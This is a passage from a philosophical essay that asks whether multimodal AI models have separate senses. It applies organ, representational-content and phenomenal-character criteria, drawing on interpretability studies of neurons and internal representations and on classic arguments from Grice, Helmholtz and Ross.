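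The same paper contains a better example of a dedicated pathway. In most of their models, Tong and colleagues gave each backbone layer two feed-forward networks, which are the part of a layer that processes each token separately. One handled only text tokens and the other only vision tokens, while attention remained shared. Models with this design predicted text better than those with a single network per layer, and produced slightly better pictures. The designers assigned each network its input type, so we don't have to infer its role from its activity. On the wide form of the criterion, such a model has a pathway for pictures that runs through the whole backbone, although it repeatedly exchanges information with the pathway for text.

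Studies of single neurons give evidence both for and against dedicated organs. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked older models about the same facts while naming the subject in text, showing it in a picture, or doing both. For each version, they ranked neurons by how strongly each one pushed the model towards the right answer. In InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, the top neurons for text and for pictures hardly overlapped, with a score of about 0.02, where 1 means the sets are identical. The top neurons for the picture alone and for the picture with the name were almost the same, with a score of 0.93.

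Fu and colleagues found that when they used existing methods to correct a fact in a model, the correction often worked for questions with a picture but not for the same questions in text. To correct both, they had to change both sets of neurons. This is stronger evidence of separation than neuron activity alone, because it shows that changing one set can leave the other route to the fact intact. But adding any picture, even an irrelevant one, might change which neurons matter, and ruling that out would require a comparison with a blank image. The neurons also contribute to recalling a fact, which happens long after the model takes in a picture.

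Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, compared a text model for mathematics with a related model that accepts pictures. They identified the neurons each model used most when solving problems, and found that 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons identified in either model were common to both. When they switched off the shared neurons in models that accept pictures, scores on a test of mathematics with pictures fell to zero. Switching off the same number of neurons at random lowered scores less.

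The two results conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues compared two input types within one model, while Cui and colleagues compared two models, which may share neurons partly because they were developed from the same language model. The two studies also tested different abilities. A model could use separate neurons to retrieve what it knows about a washing machine from a photo and from a name, and then use the same neurons to work out what the repair will cost. People likewise have separate senses but do arithmetic the same way whether they see the numbers or hear them.

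### Selective activity and dedication

A part is selective if it responds mainly to one kind of input. It is dedicated only if its function is to take in that input. Suppose a busy hospital sends its extra eye patients to whichever ward has free beds. One ward may have only eye patients for a while, but it isn't an eye clinic, and those patients would do equally well in another ward. Similarly, the picture experts in Kimi-VL seem to be selective but not dedicated.

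Makin and Krakauer warn about a similar mistake in maps of the brain, which often label each area by its strongest input and hide the weaker ones. They describe a study of mice in which a stroke destroyed the patch of cortex that mainly served one whisker. Some cells in neighbouring patches had already responded to that whisker before the stroke, and they became more active when the researchers plucked the other whiskers and forced the mice to rely on it. No new cells switched to that whisker, even though the neighbouring patches seemed to have taken over the destroyed patch's job. A map that showed only the main input of each patch would have left out these cells' earlier responses to the whisker.

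The picture experts are unlikely to be an organ or an essential part of one, partly because evidence suggests that load balancing creates most of the group in Kimi-VL. A defender could reply that a part can be dedicated without being indispensable, as an eye is an organ of sight even though someone who loses it can still see with the other. The experts also learned from the pictures that the router sent them, so training did shape them for pictures to some degree. But Ge and colleagues removed the whole group at once, which is more like removing both eyes, and the models still answered questions about pictures.

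Conversely, a model can process inputs separately without having separate parts for them. The early layers of Gemma 4 12B, which Harwath and colleagues studied, are an example. They contain no dedicated organ if an organ has to be a distinct part. Someone who cares more about the route than the parts might still say that each input has its own pathway.

The wide form would be too demanding even for people if it required pathways to stay separate all the way. Makin and Krakauer say much evidence suggests that most of the human neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, responds to more than one sense. So a shared backbone doesn't by itself show that a model has only one sense. Qwen3-VL's picture encoder is a good candidate for a dedicated organ even if everything after it is shared, much as a snake's eyes and pits remain two organs after their signals meet.

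## Applying the representational content criterion

The content criterion separates senses by what they let a creature represent, regardless of the machinery involved. A model that sends a photo and a recording through one shared network could still have two senses if the photo lets it represent things that the recording doesn't. A state's content is how the world would have to be for that state to be accurate. For example, a state in the model that represents a washing machine as white is accurate only if the washing machine is white.

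Aristotle divided what we perceive into proper and common sensibles. A proper sensible is a property that only one sense can detect, such as colour for sight, sound for hearing and flavour for taste. Common sensibles, which include shape, size, number and movement, can be detected by more than one sense. On this view, sight and hearing are separate senses because each has its own proper sensibles.

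### The shape of a coin

The standard difficulty is that sight and touch both represent shape. Nudds's *Is Seeing Just Like Feeling?* examines a reply by the philosopher Fred Dretske. When we see a square we also see its colour, and when we feel one we also feel its temperature. On his view, the two senses differ in the range of properties each represents, even though the ranges overlap.

Nudds thinks the representational content criterion works only while we use one sense at a time. Suppose someone looks at a coin in her hand and holds it so that she can see its shape but not feel it. Now suppose she feels the shape but doesn't see it, and everything else stays the same. In both cases, her experience represents a round, cool, silver-coloured coin, so the properties it represents can't explain why she sees the shape in one case and feels it in the other.

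A model can easily be in the same position, because it takes its inputs together. Suppose the owner's photo shows the machine's round door, and her typed line says only that the machine is old. In a second message, the photo cuts off the door, and she types that the machine is old and the door is round. After either message, the model may represent an old white machine with a round door, and one can't tell from that content whether the roundness came from the photo or the text.

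The coin case is less of a problem for counting senses. Even if content can't classify a single episode as seeing or feeling, we can still ask what each route could convey by itself, and only the photo could have conveyed the machine's colour. But to ask this we must already be able to tell the routes apart, perhaps by looking for dedicated parts, so the content criterion depends on something like the organ criterion. Nudds notices a similar dependence in people. If sorting experiences by the organ or mechanism that produces them yields the familiar five senses, then the organ or mechanism is already enough to distinguish the senses, without appeal to experience.

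### What gives a model's states content

All of this assumes that a model's states are about washing machines. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what could make a network's lists of numbers be about anything outside it. Their two-part answer comes from theories that philosophers developed for brains.

The first part of the criterion is information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and some neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges make them fire. But a representation must also be capable of error, and smoke can't misrepresent fire. The second part, a history of selection, makes error possible. Evolution favoured those neurons because they responded to edges, so they have the function of detecting edges, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents. In an artificial network, training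 can be the selection process.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two steps that researchers can use to test some of this directly. They first train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a feature, such as the machine's colour, from the model's internal numbers. This tests whether the model holds information about the feature. They then alter those numbers and check whether the model's answers change accordingly, which tests whether the model uses the information. Neither step shows that the internal state can misrepresent the feature. Showing that also requires a view about what training selected the state to do.

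Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that picture input doesn't settle whether a model's internal states are about the world, even though a photo seems closer to the world than a sentence does. They imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model's words would have extremely rich links to sights and sounds, but those links would connect some of its lists of numbers to others, leaving open whether any of them were about the world. In a later post about the paper, they write that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space.

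Their example of a model that fails the criterion is CLIP, the network that processes pictures for LLaVA. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and they see no obvious way for this training to give its internal states the function of tracking the world. They think a text-only model does better if it has been trained further on people's ratings of whether its answers are true, because the facts then help determine which internal states training preserves.

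The verdict on CLIP may be too strict. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively allow that a network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game represents the board, because keeping track of the board helps it predict. Keeping track of which photos contain dogs similarly helps CLIP match photos to captions.

If a model's picture states were only about patterns of pixels, and its audio states only about patterns of sound samples, their contents would not overlap at all. The content criterion would then separate them more cleanly than it separates sight from touch, but it would be hard to call them sight and hearing, because neither would be about colours or noises in the world. The case for contents about the world is stronger for models whose developers reward correct answers about photos. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics,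 because their training connects what the camera picks up with whether an action succeeds.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objected that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until their internal states guide them successfully. If that is enough for content, a great many machines have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they hold that content doesn't require a mind, understanding or consciousness. But if so many machines have content, having it is weak evidence of having a sense.

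### Colour and pitch learned from text

Models can learn a surprising amount about colour from text, even though colour is the obvious candidate for something that only pictures let a model represent. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested three OpenAI models that are now long out of date. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had learned only from text, and GPT-4 from images as well. The researchers gave each model three examples of human ratings and asked it how similar two stimuli were, using only typed descriptions, such as the code #FF0000 for a shade of red. They averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with human data.

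| Domain | Stimuli | Correlation with human data |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 pure tones | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 spoken consonants | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

People don't fully agree with each other either. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters in half, the two halves' ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as anyone could expect on those two. The models' ratings also had the right structure. Colours formed the familiar colour wheel when those GPT-4 rated as similar were placed close together, and GPT-3 rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

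GPT-4's advantage over the other two models was 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste. If it had learned something special about colour from images, its advantage should have been largest for colour. Lee, Park and colleagues got a similar result in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), where they asked models to rate how strongly each of 3,611 English words evokes sight, hearing and four other senses. GPT-4o could take sound and video as well as pictures, but its ratings were no closer to human ratings than GPT-4's. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough test of what the extra inputs contribute.

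Wang and colleagues, whose "see" and "hear" prompts came up earlier, examined the models' internal states instead of asking for ratings. They gave text-only Qwen3 models 1,024 captions of pictures from Wikipedia and 975 captions of sounds. The model read each caption, sometimes with a cue to see or hear what it described, and wrote a 128-token continuation. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over the continuation to get one list of numbers per caption. They also ran the pictures through a network trained only on images, and the sounds through one trained only on audio.

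The lists from two different networks aren't directly comparable, so Wang and colleagues compared neighbourhoods. For each item i, they found the k items whose lists were most similar to its own in the language model, N(i), and the k most similar in the picture or sound network, N′(i). The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

In the largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters), the "see" cue raised alignment with the picture network and lowered it with the sound network, and the "hear" cue did the opposite. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a rice dish, and no cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the "see" cue, the model described rice, omelette and sauce, and the caption's neighbours were other foods.

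The cue had this effect only through the text the model then wrote. Rewriting that text without its sensory words lowered the alignment. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also lowered it, so the details had to suit the scene. The practical benefit was small. When a 14-billion-parameter model answered 2,334 questions about pictures from captions alone, telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14.

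### The colour of this machine

These models had learned about colour in general. A person blind from birth can also know that red is more like orange than like green, but without help she can't tell what colour the mug in front of her is. A proper sensible has to be something a sense can now register in a particular object.

Pictures of objects in the wrong colour separate the two abilities. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) describes a set of photos of everyday objects, each recoloured in a colour the object rarely has. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these pictures. For example, a model receives a picture of a blue strawberry and has to answer either what colour this strawberry is, which it can only learn from the picture, or what colour strawberries usually are. The analysis covers only pictures for which a model got both answers right, so it doesn't show how often models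 succeed, but in each of those cases the model distinguished the object's usual colour from its colour in the picture.

A typed sentence could also have supplied the colour, if someone had written that the strawberry was blue. On the strictest reading of "proper", colour isn't proper to pictures, and neither is anything else that people can put into words. But the same reasoning would make colour a common sensible for humans, since we can hear about the colour of a car we haven't seen. Aristotle's distinction between proper and common sensibles only makes sense if we leave out properties that someone else has detected and reported. The table leaves out such properties for the washing-machine message, and counts a typed description as a report.

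| Property | Photo | Recording | Typed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of this machine | Yes | No | Only as a report |
| Shape of its door | Yes | No | Only as a report |
| Pitch of this rattle | No | Yes | Only as a report |
| Number of things | Yes, such as knobs | Yes, such as knocks | Only as a report |
| Which words someone used | Yes, from a screenshot | Yes, if she speaks | Yes |

By this version of the criterion, the photo and the recording belong to different senses, because colour is proper to one and pitch to the other. Text has no proper sensible, since the only thing it conveys without relying on a report is which words someone used, and a screenshot or a voice note can convey that too. If Ross is right that every sense needs its own range of qualities, text isn't a sense. A typed list of pixel values from a camera arguably isn't anybody's report, which raises Chalmers's puzzle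 about translated photos again, but colour would then be common to images and text and proper to neither.

Pitch may not be proper to recordings either, because the owner can send the rattle as a spectrogram. *Vision Language Models Are Few-Shot Audio Spectrogram Classifiers* (2024) reports that models that accept images but not audio can identify some sounds this way. Speech is much harder. In *Seeing isn't Hearing*, Loakman, James and Lin (2025) made spectrograms and waveforms of more than 4,000 spoken English words and had models choose the right transcription from four. The models rarely did better than chance, even after extra training on such images.

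That result doesn't make speech sounds proper to audio input, since expert phoneticians can read spectrograms and a model with more suitable training might learn to. Their skill doesn't make speech visible either, because a phonetician sees dark and light bands and works out the word from them. If we count only what a state represents without that kind of inference, pitch can remain proper to hearing, and a spectrogram gives a model the brightness and position of marks on an image. But nobody has a clear way to identify that kind of inference inside a network, where every layer computes something from the layer before.

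The range of properties also depends on engineering decisions that have no equivalent in Aristotle. For example, the sound codes in Apertus 1.5 leave out a recording's overall loudness, so the owner would have to type it in, even though loudness seems clearly proper to hearing.

### Things a model can't name

A sceptic might suspect the photo adds very little to what words could provide, because the model converts everything it sees into named things. Su and Kreshuk (2026) found some evidence for this in *Open-Weight MLLMs Cannot Compare What They Cannot Name*. They drew pairs of ants whose body parts varied in size and asked models which ant had, for example, the longer legs. The models could answer left, right or about the same, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the newest open model they tested, scored 90.5 percent for legs and 89.9 percent for bristles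 but only 38.6 percent for mandibles, the ant's jaws. When they coloured the mandibles green and asked what they were, the model chose the right name from nine options 0.4 percent of the time.

The comparison itself was no harder for mandibles than for legs. Su and Kreshuk suggest that the model attaches the word "mandibles" to some other part of the ant that it recognises, and then compares the wrong part.

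If so, the model's problem lies in connecting the word to the picture. Another result in the paper supports this. When the mandibles were coloured green in the pictures to be compared and called "the object", Qwen3.8 scored 81.4 percent. It still couldn't name the part, but it could represent which one was longer. Naming a part isn't sufficient for comparing it either, because the model recognised antennae 97.5 percent of the time but compared them correctly only 57 percent of the time. So the paper's title is a little too strong. The photo gives the model contents that it has no word for, although it often fails to find them when the question uses a word.

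Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the more radical possibility that models track features that don't correspond to any human concept. A model's picture input could then have proper sensibles that we wouldn't think to test for. A list of colours, shapes and pitches would miss these, as well as any such feature that the model detects in both pictures and sounds. This matters for the suggestion that a model has a single mixed sense of an unfamiliar kind.

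### One concept from several sources

The best evidence that content doesn't divide by source comes from the middle and later layers of the backbone. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever form the inputs take. They compared 1,000 pictures with their captions in LLaVA and Chameleon. A picture's internal representation was more similar to that of its own caption than to that of another picture's caption. They found the same for 1,000 sounds and their labels in SALMONN, a model that takes audio and text.

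They also gave LLaVA plain squares of colour and searched its whole vocabulary for the entry closest to each patch's representation. In some middle layers, that entry was the name of the right colour more than 20 percent of the time.

Similar representations might still have no effect on the model's answers, so the researchers tested this by changing them. They gave Chameleon images containing two colours, such as red and green. At the patches of one colour, they replaced the internal states with numbers computed from the words for the old colour and a new one, such as "red" and "blue". Then they asked the model which two colours were in the image. With the change made at the best layer, the model named the new colour and the untouched one in over 80 percent of the 48 cases. If the change had simply made the model more likely to write "blue", it should have affected the answer for the untouched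 colour too. In a similar test with animal noises, pushing SALMONN's states toward the word for an animal that isn't a mammal made the model more likely to answer that the sound didn't come from a mammal.

In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) doubt the method of comparing whole representations, because most of the numbers in a representation are unrelated to the concept in question and some neurons are highly active for every input. In the three audio models they tested, whether a sound and a label matched accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in how similar their representations were.

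They looked instead at individual neurons. For each label, such as "angry", they found the neurons that responded more to an angry voice than to other voices, and the neurons that responded more to sentences such as "The speaker feels angry" than to other sentences. They took the 100 or 200 most distinctive neurons of each kind. Matching sounds and sentences shared many more of these neurons than mismatched ones did, for animal noises, emotions and spoken languages. The pattern was similar for male and female voices, but with only two labels they couldn't test it properly.

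Next, Lin and colleagues changed the activity of the common neurons in a direction computed from text alone. For 42 of 72 combinations of model and label, this made the model report the target label significantly more often than the same change to random neurons did. In the most striking case, Qwen2.5-Omni reported "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20 percent of them without the change and 45 percent with the most effective set of random neurons.

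Switching the common neurons off had the opposite effect. Qwen2.5-Omni began to fail at recognizing emotions once the researchers had switched off 1,618 of the neurons for that task, but it didn't begin to fail at its other tasks until they had switched off about 72,000. They found this selective damage in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were in DeSTA2.5-Audio, which differs from the other two models in several ways, including that its developers didn't train the backbone on audio.

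These experiments meet Millière and Buckner's two conditions fairly well, since the neurons carry information about the speaker's mood and the model uses it. The silent recordings even seem to cause misrepresentation, because the model represents a happy speaker when there is no speaker. But an angry voice and the sentence "The speaker feels angry" have the same content at this stage, so the content criterion can't distinguish hearing from reading there.

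### Shared concepts in brains

People have shared concepts too. Someone who sees a dog and someone who hears one bark both think of a dog. Wu, Yu and colleagues took the name of their hypothesis from a neuroscience theory on which a hub in the anterior temporal lobe stores meanings and connects to areas for each sense, called spokes. If that theory is right, people have both a shared hub and several senses, so finding a hub in a model is no evidence that the model lacks several senses. Whether it has them depends on whether it also has something like the spokes.

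In models with separate encoders, the encoders are obvious candidates. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) found that models without encoders can develop encoder-like representations in the early and middle layers of the backbone when given lightly projected patches, slices of sound or discrete picture codes. This agrees with Harwath and colleagues' finding about Gemma 4 12B, and with the separate circuits that other researchers found for picture and text versions of a task.

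Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, measured how the balance changes with depth in two versions of LLaVA. At each layer they took the information that the model's states carry about the answer to a question, and divided it into four parts:

I = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is information available from either the picture tokens or the question tokens alone. U_V is available only from the picture tokens, U_L only from the question tokens, and S only from the two together. U_V was largest in the early layers and had fallen to about 6 percent of the total by the last layer, while U_L had risen to about 82 percent.

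The 82 percent is compatible with an answer that depends heavily on the photo, because U_L measures where the information is, regardless of where it came from. Attention can copy the machine's colour from the picture tokens to the question tokens, where it then counts toward U_L. When the researchers blocked this route, more of the information stayed with the picture tokens, as expected if the model normally moves it.

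The content criterion gives separate senses for pictures and sounds when applied to a model's early layers, because the states there concern patches of colour or moments of sound. It gives only one sense when applied to the later layers. For people, we apply the criterion to the early stage. Seeing and hearing can both make us think of a dog, but nobody takes this as a reason to deny that we see and hear. We should treat a model the same way unless there is some reason to judge it by its last layers.

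### Patches, codes and pictures

So far the criterion has concerned what a state represents, not how it represents it. Some philosophers also require perception to have an iconic format, like that of a picture. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe images as entirely iconic and language as iconic only to a limited degree. They mention that a model might therefore have more direct access to shapes through images than through words.

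A photo has this structure in the file, but the backbone receives a sequence. If the photo is a grid of 32 by 32 patches, a patch and the one directly below it are 32 places apart in that sequence. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) describes the usual remedy, adding position embeddings that approximately preserve the two-dimensional arrangement. Each patch then still stands for one part of the scene, and the embeddings indicate which patches belong next to each other, even though the sequence isn't laid out as a picture. That seems to be enough for an iconic format, unless one requires the representation itself to be spread out in space.

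Less of the structure is preserved within a patch. Gemma 4 12B's projection mixes values from across a patch into each number of the patch's embedding, so no part of the embedding represents the top left corner, for example. The format is therefore iconic only down to the size of a patch. It also becomes less iconic in deeper layers, as attention mixes information from different patches. Su and Kreshuk's analysis of an image encoder suggests that fine visual structure may fade faster for things the model doesn't recognise.

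Discrete codes, such as those in Apertus 1.5, keep the arrangement of an image's patches, so they still form a kind of picture, like a mosaic made from a fixed stock of tiles. They lose smooth variation, however, because their numbers are arbitrary labels. The sound codes in LongCat-Next are a partial exception, since a small change in the sound may alter only the finer of their eight levels.

| Input | Parts stand for parts | Varies smoothly with the scene or sound |
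|---|---|---|
| Patches in Gemma 4 12B | Yes, patch by patch | Yes |
| Picture codes in Apertus 1.5 | Yes, patch by patch | No |
| Sound codes in LongCat-Next | Yes, moment by moment | Partly |
| Typed list of pixel values | Yes, number by number | No |
| Ordinary sentence | No | No |

The loss of smooth variation doesn't prevent a model from representing colour. Chameleon receives pictures as discrete codes, and Wu, Yu and colleagues swapped one colour for another in it. They tested only red, green, blue and black because the model couldn't reliably recognise other colours, but the codes may not be the cause, since Chameleon is a small model from 2024. A backbone can also learn similar embeddings for codes that stand for similar patches, which would restore some of the variation the numbering leaves out.

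Photos and recordings therefore have an iconic format, unlike ordinary sentences, whichever of these designs a model uses. The format doesn't distinguish photos from recordings, since both have it. Some text is iconic too. A typed list of pixel values has a part for each part of the scene, so someone who denies that a model perceives the scene through the list needs a different reason.

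## Applying the phenomenal character criterion

Under the phenomenal character criterion, the washing-machine photo and the recording belong to different senses if taking in one feels different to the model from taking in the other. Philosophers disagree about whether this criterion is separate from the representational content criterion.

### Martians with two pairs of eyes

Grice first tried to separate the senses without mentioning what it is like to use them. Content alone doesn't separate them because, as Nudds's coin case shows, a list of the properties someone perceives doesn't indicate which she saw and which she felt. The obvious remedy is to add the stimulus and the organ, so that she sees the properties she detects with her eyes, by light, and feels those she detects with her hands, by pressure.

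Grice's Martian example is meant to show that this remedy isn't enough. Like Macpherson's Four-Eyes, the Martians have two pairs of eyes, one above the other, and both pairs respond to light. Their language has no word that clearly means "see". They "x" things with the upper eyes and "y" them with the lower ones, and they detect colour, size and shape both ways. Judging by content, stimulus and organ, we would call both seeing. But Grice thinks we would still want to ask the Martians whether x-ing something blue is like y-ing it blue. If they replied that there was "all the difference in the world", we should conclude that at least one isn't seeing, even if we couldn't tell which. Experience would then distinguish senses that the other three criteria can't.

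Grice considers two objections. The first is that the Martians' claim is meaningless unless the difference shows up in something other people can observe. He doubts this, but describes how the difference could show up. If a Martian gained the use of its lower eyes late in life, while something blocked the upper ones, it might at first be unable to apply its colour words to what the lower eyes detected.

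The second objection is that Martian colour words might be ambiguous, as "sweet" can mean sweet-smelling or sweet-tasting. X-ing and y-ing would then detect different properties, so content alone could distinguish them. Grice replies that this argument is circular if it uses the difference between the senses to show that the properties differ. He adds that Martians would classify nearly the same things as blue with either pair of eyes, so "blue" would name one property that they could check in two ways.

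Ross changes the story so that the Martians' two sets of eyes are alike in every respect, including what they detect and what they evolved for, and it seems clear that these are organs of one sense. He then argues that detecting the same range of qualities would be enough for one sense even if the organs, stimuli and evolutionary purposes differed. But his version leaves out the Martians' answer, which was Grice's main evidence. The disagreement is therefore about whether the Martians could truthfully give that answer while detecting the same properties with both sets.

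### Whether character is more than content

Representationalism, also called intentionalism, is the view that an experience's content fully determines what it is like. On this view, if x-ing and y-ing both represent a thing as blue and round, they must feel the same in those respects. *Martian Colours* (Gatzia 2008) describes how Ross tried to defend this view in an earlier paper. Ross proposed that each sense specialises in a range of properties, so two faculties with the same range are one sense, and we never need to ask how they feel.

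Gatzia objects that Ross's proposal ignores the difference the Martians report. The proposal may also be circular. To decide whether taste and smell are two senses, we would have to know whether flavour and odour are two properties, and we may be able to distinguish those only by the senses that detect them. Ross could avoid the circle by identifying each property with a physical property of objects, but many philosophers and vision scientists deny that this can be done for colour.

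A human version of the dispute concerns properties that two senses share. According to Nudds, Dretske accepts that a blind person who knows what movement is also knows what it is like to see movement. For Dretske, any difference between seeing and feeling movement comes from the other properties each sense represents. Dominic Lopes thinks that seeing a cube's shape feels different "through and through" from touching it.

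Introspection doesn't easily settle this, because when we try to describe seeing the cube, we end up describing the cube, as Macpherson noted. Grice accepted this, but thought it unfair to demand a description of seeing that mentions no properties. He held that visual experiences have a "generic resemblance", which we can notice and label with the word "look", but perhaps not describe further.

In *The Significance of the Senses*, Nudds doubts that every visual experience resembles other visual experiences more than it resembles any experience of touch. Nudds also distrusts a property that philosophers introduce only to explain how we sort the senses. That complaint seems fair, but it doesn't show that representationalism is true. Someone could also accept representationalism and give up the idea that all experiences of one sense share a character.

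If representationalism is right, this criterion adds nothing to the content criterion. The photo and the recording would feel different to a conscious model because one represents colour and the other pitch. But if Grice is right, two models could represent exactly the same things and still differ in how many senses they have.

### If the model has no experience

A model without experience might have no senses, or the phenomenal character criterion might be the wrong test for it. Matthen describes a criterion that would support the conclusion that it has no senses, although he doesn't think experience should decide the matter. By that criterion, a sense supplies consciously available content, which its owner can use as a reason for belief. The body's carbon dioxide monitor doesn't count as a sense under this criterion, because a runner has no access to its output and so isn't disbelieving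 it when she deliberately slows her breathing.

A model could weigh one input against others without being conscious. Qwen2.5-Omni pointed out conflicts between its inputs instead of accepting one of them, which is roughly what a person does when she doubts her eyes. That ability therefore isn't a good reason to hold that senses require experience.

Unconscious perception in humans supports the second answer. People with damage to the primary visual cortex can lose all awareness of part of their visual field. Some of them still do better than chance when asked to guess what is there, a condition called blindsight. Ross reports that they can guess shape, orientation, location and even colour. If such a patient correctly guesses that a light is red, she has surely used sight rather than hearing, even though she had no experience of red. We can therefore assign a perception to a sense without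 knowing what it was like.

The evidence from blindsight isn't conclusive. Patients don't trust their guesses, and Nudds, in *The senses as psychological kinds*, rejects the view that blindsight is perception without experience. We might also call blindsight a form of sight only because the same eyes normally produce visual experiences, and a model that had never been conscious would have had no such experiences. But biologists identify the senses of bees without first deciding whether bees are conscious, so a comparison with conscious experience doesn't seem essential to identifying a sense.

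Part of the disagreement may be about the word "sense". *Individuating the Senses of ‘Smell’* argues that the word has two complementary meanings, a physiological channel and a kind of experience. If a model's parts can stand in for physiology, an unconscious model could have two senses in the physiological meaning but none in the experiential one.

Ross thinks that a state can have sensory qualities without being conscious. He applies this to Keeley's example of pheromone detection, arguing that the system has such qualities if we can arrange its states by how similar they are, as we can with colours. Otherwise, he suspects that they aren't perceptual states, and compares them to the widening of a pupil. If he is right about unconscious qualities, we could check whether a model's states can be arranged this way without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

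### If it has experience

A conscious model that accepts pictures and sound wouldn't necessarily have two kinds of experience. Both inputs might produce the same kind, or only one of them might produce any experience at all. Counting encoders wouldn't show how many kinds the model has, at least on a view that Nudds attributes to the philosopher E. J. Lowe. Lowe argues that an artificial device could give someone blind from birth visual experiences, and that these experiences would be visual because of their character, whatever caused them. By the same reasoning, a model could have one kind of experience with two encoders, or two kinds without any encoders.

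Synaesthesia gives some evidence that the kind of input doesn't determine the kind of experience. Gatzia describes one person who experienced a French tenor's voice as red and green. Another, a colour-blind man, saw numbers tinged with colours he couldn't see in objects, and he called these colours "Martian colors".

Ross suggests that synaesthetes merely associate a colour with a sound or a number. Gatzia disputes this, citing experiments in which people looked for a triangle made of 2s among 5s, all printed in black. Synaesthetes who see numbers in colour found the triangle faster and more accurately than other people, apparently because the 2s stood out. This supports the claim that the colours are perceptual, at least for numbers, though both the input and the experience in that test were visual.

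HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni is the closest of the models discussed so far to Grice's Martians, because it receives each picture both as an encoder's embeddings and as discrete codes. One could adapt Grice's test by teaching a similar model colour words using only the embeddings, and then giving it only the codes. It would probably fail to name the colours at first, because its training wouldn't have connected the codes with those words. But this would only show that the model has to learn two representations of blue separately, which could be true of a model with no experience at all. The test can therefore show that the two representations differ, but it can't show how anything feels.

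### Helmholtz's test

Comparing qualities is more promising than describing the feel of a whole sense. In *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz (1878) observed that we can pass from blue through violet and carmine to scarlet, and that yellow is more like orange than like blue, but that it is meaningless to ask whether sweet is more like red or more like blue. He concluded that two qualities belong to the same sense if we can pass gradually from one to the other. Following Fichte, he called the qualities of one sense a "circle of quality". Wundt's *Outlines of Psychology* makes much the same point about pressure, tone and light, each of which forms a continuous system with no transition to any other.

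In Ross's more exact version, two qualities are connected if a series of qualities leads from one to the other and the perceiver can't tell neighbours in the series apart. Such a series connects red to orange and to every other colour, but not to the note C-sharp. According to Richardson's *What is distinctive about the senses?* (2009), some work of this kind can be seen as an attempt to put Grice's criterion on a scientific basis.

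The test yields too many senses if every gap between qualities counts as a boundary. No series of small steps leads from red to movement, although we see both, or from warmth to hardness, although we feel both. Ross therefore treats a series connecting two ranges of qualities as evidence of a single sense, but doesn't conclude that there are two senses when no such series exists.

Even a smooth connection between two kinds of experience may not be enough to make them one sense. Suppose biologists found that what a pit viper detects with its pits merges smoothly into what it sees as brightness. Ross would classify the pits as organs of sight. Gray thinks we might also have to consider that the pits detect radiation from warm bodies in a way that vision doesn't. He doubts that measuring similarity can settle the question.

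### The test on a model's internal states

To apply Helmholtz's test to a model, we could look for a series of inputs x₀, x₁, …, xₙ that starts with a red patch and ends with a high tone. If h(x) is the list of numbers that input x produces at some layer of the backbone, each step must satisfy:

d(h(xᵢ), h(xᵢ₊₁)) < ε

Here d is the distance between two states, and ε is the largest distance that counts as a small step. One might set ε at the distance where the model's answers begin to show that it can tell two inputs apart.

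Each state in the series has to come from a real input. Otherwise the test is trivial, because we can turn any list of numbers into any other of the same length by changing each number a little at a time. In any model whose embeddings all have the same length, a red patch would then be connected to a high tone, and the word "sweet" to the word "Tuesday".

In a model that receives continuous patches, colours pass the test easily at the point of entry. A plain red patch might have the pixel values (255, 0, 0) and an orange one (255, 165, 0). Raising the green value by one at a time takes us from red to orange in 165 steps. If the patch goes through a linear projection, as in Gemma 4 12B, each step changes the embedding by the same small amount.

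The same arithmetic can connect colours to sounds. Suppose a model stores both black and silence as zeros, and its picture and sound projections are linear and add no constant. Black and silence then have the same embedding, all zeros. We could fade the red patch to black, replace it with a silent slice of sound, and then gradually raise the volume of a high tone. The embedding would change only in small steps. Yet black isn't like silence in our experience, and it would be strange to conclude that the model sees and hears with one sense. Position embeddings or source markers could break the connection, but then a minor engineering choice would determine the number of senses.

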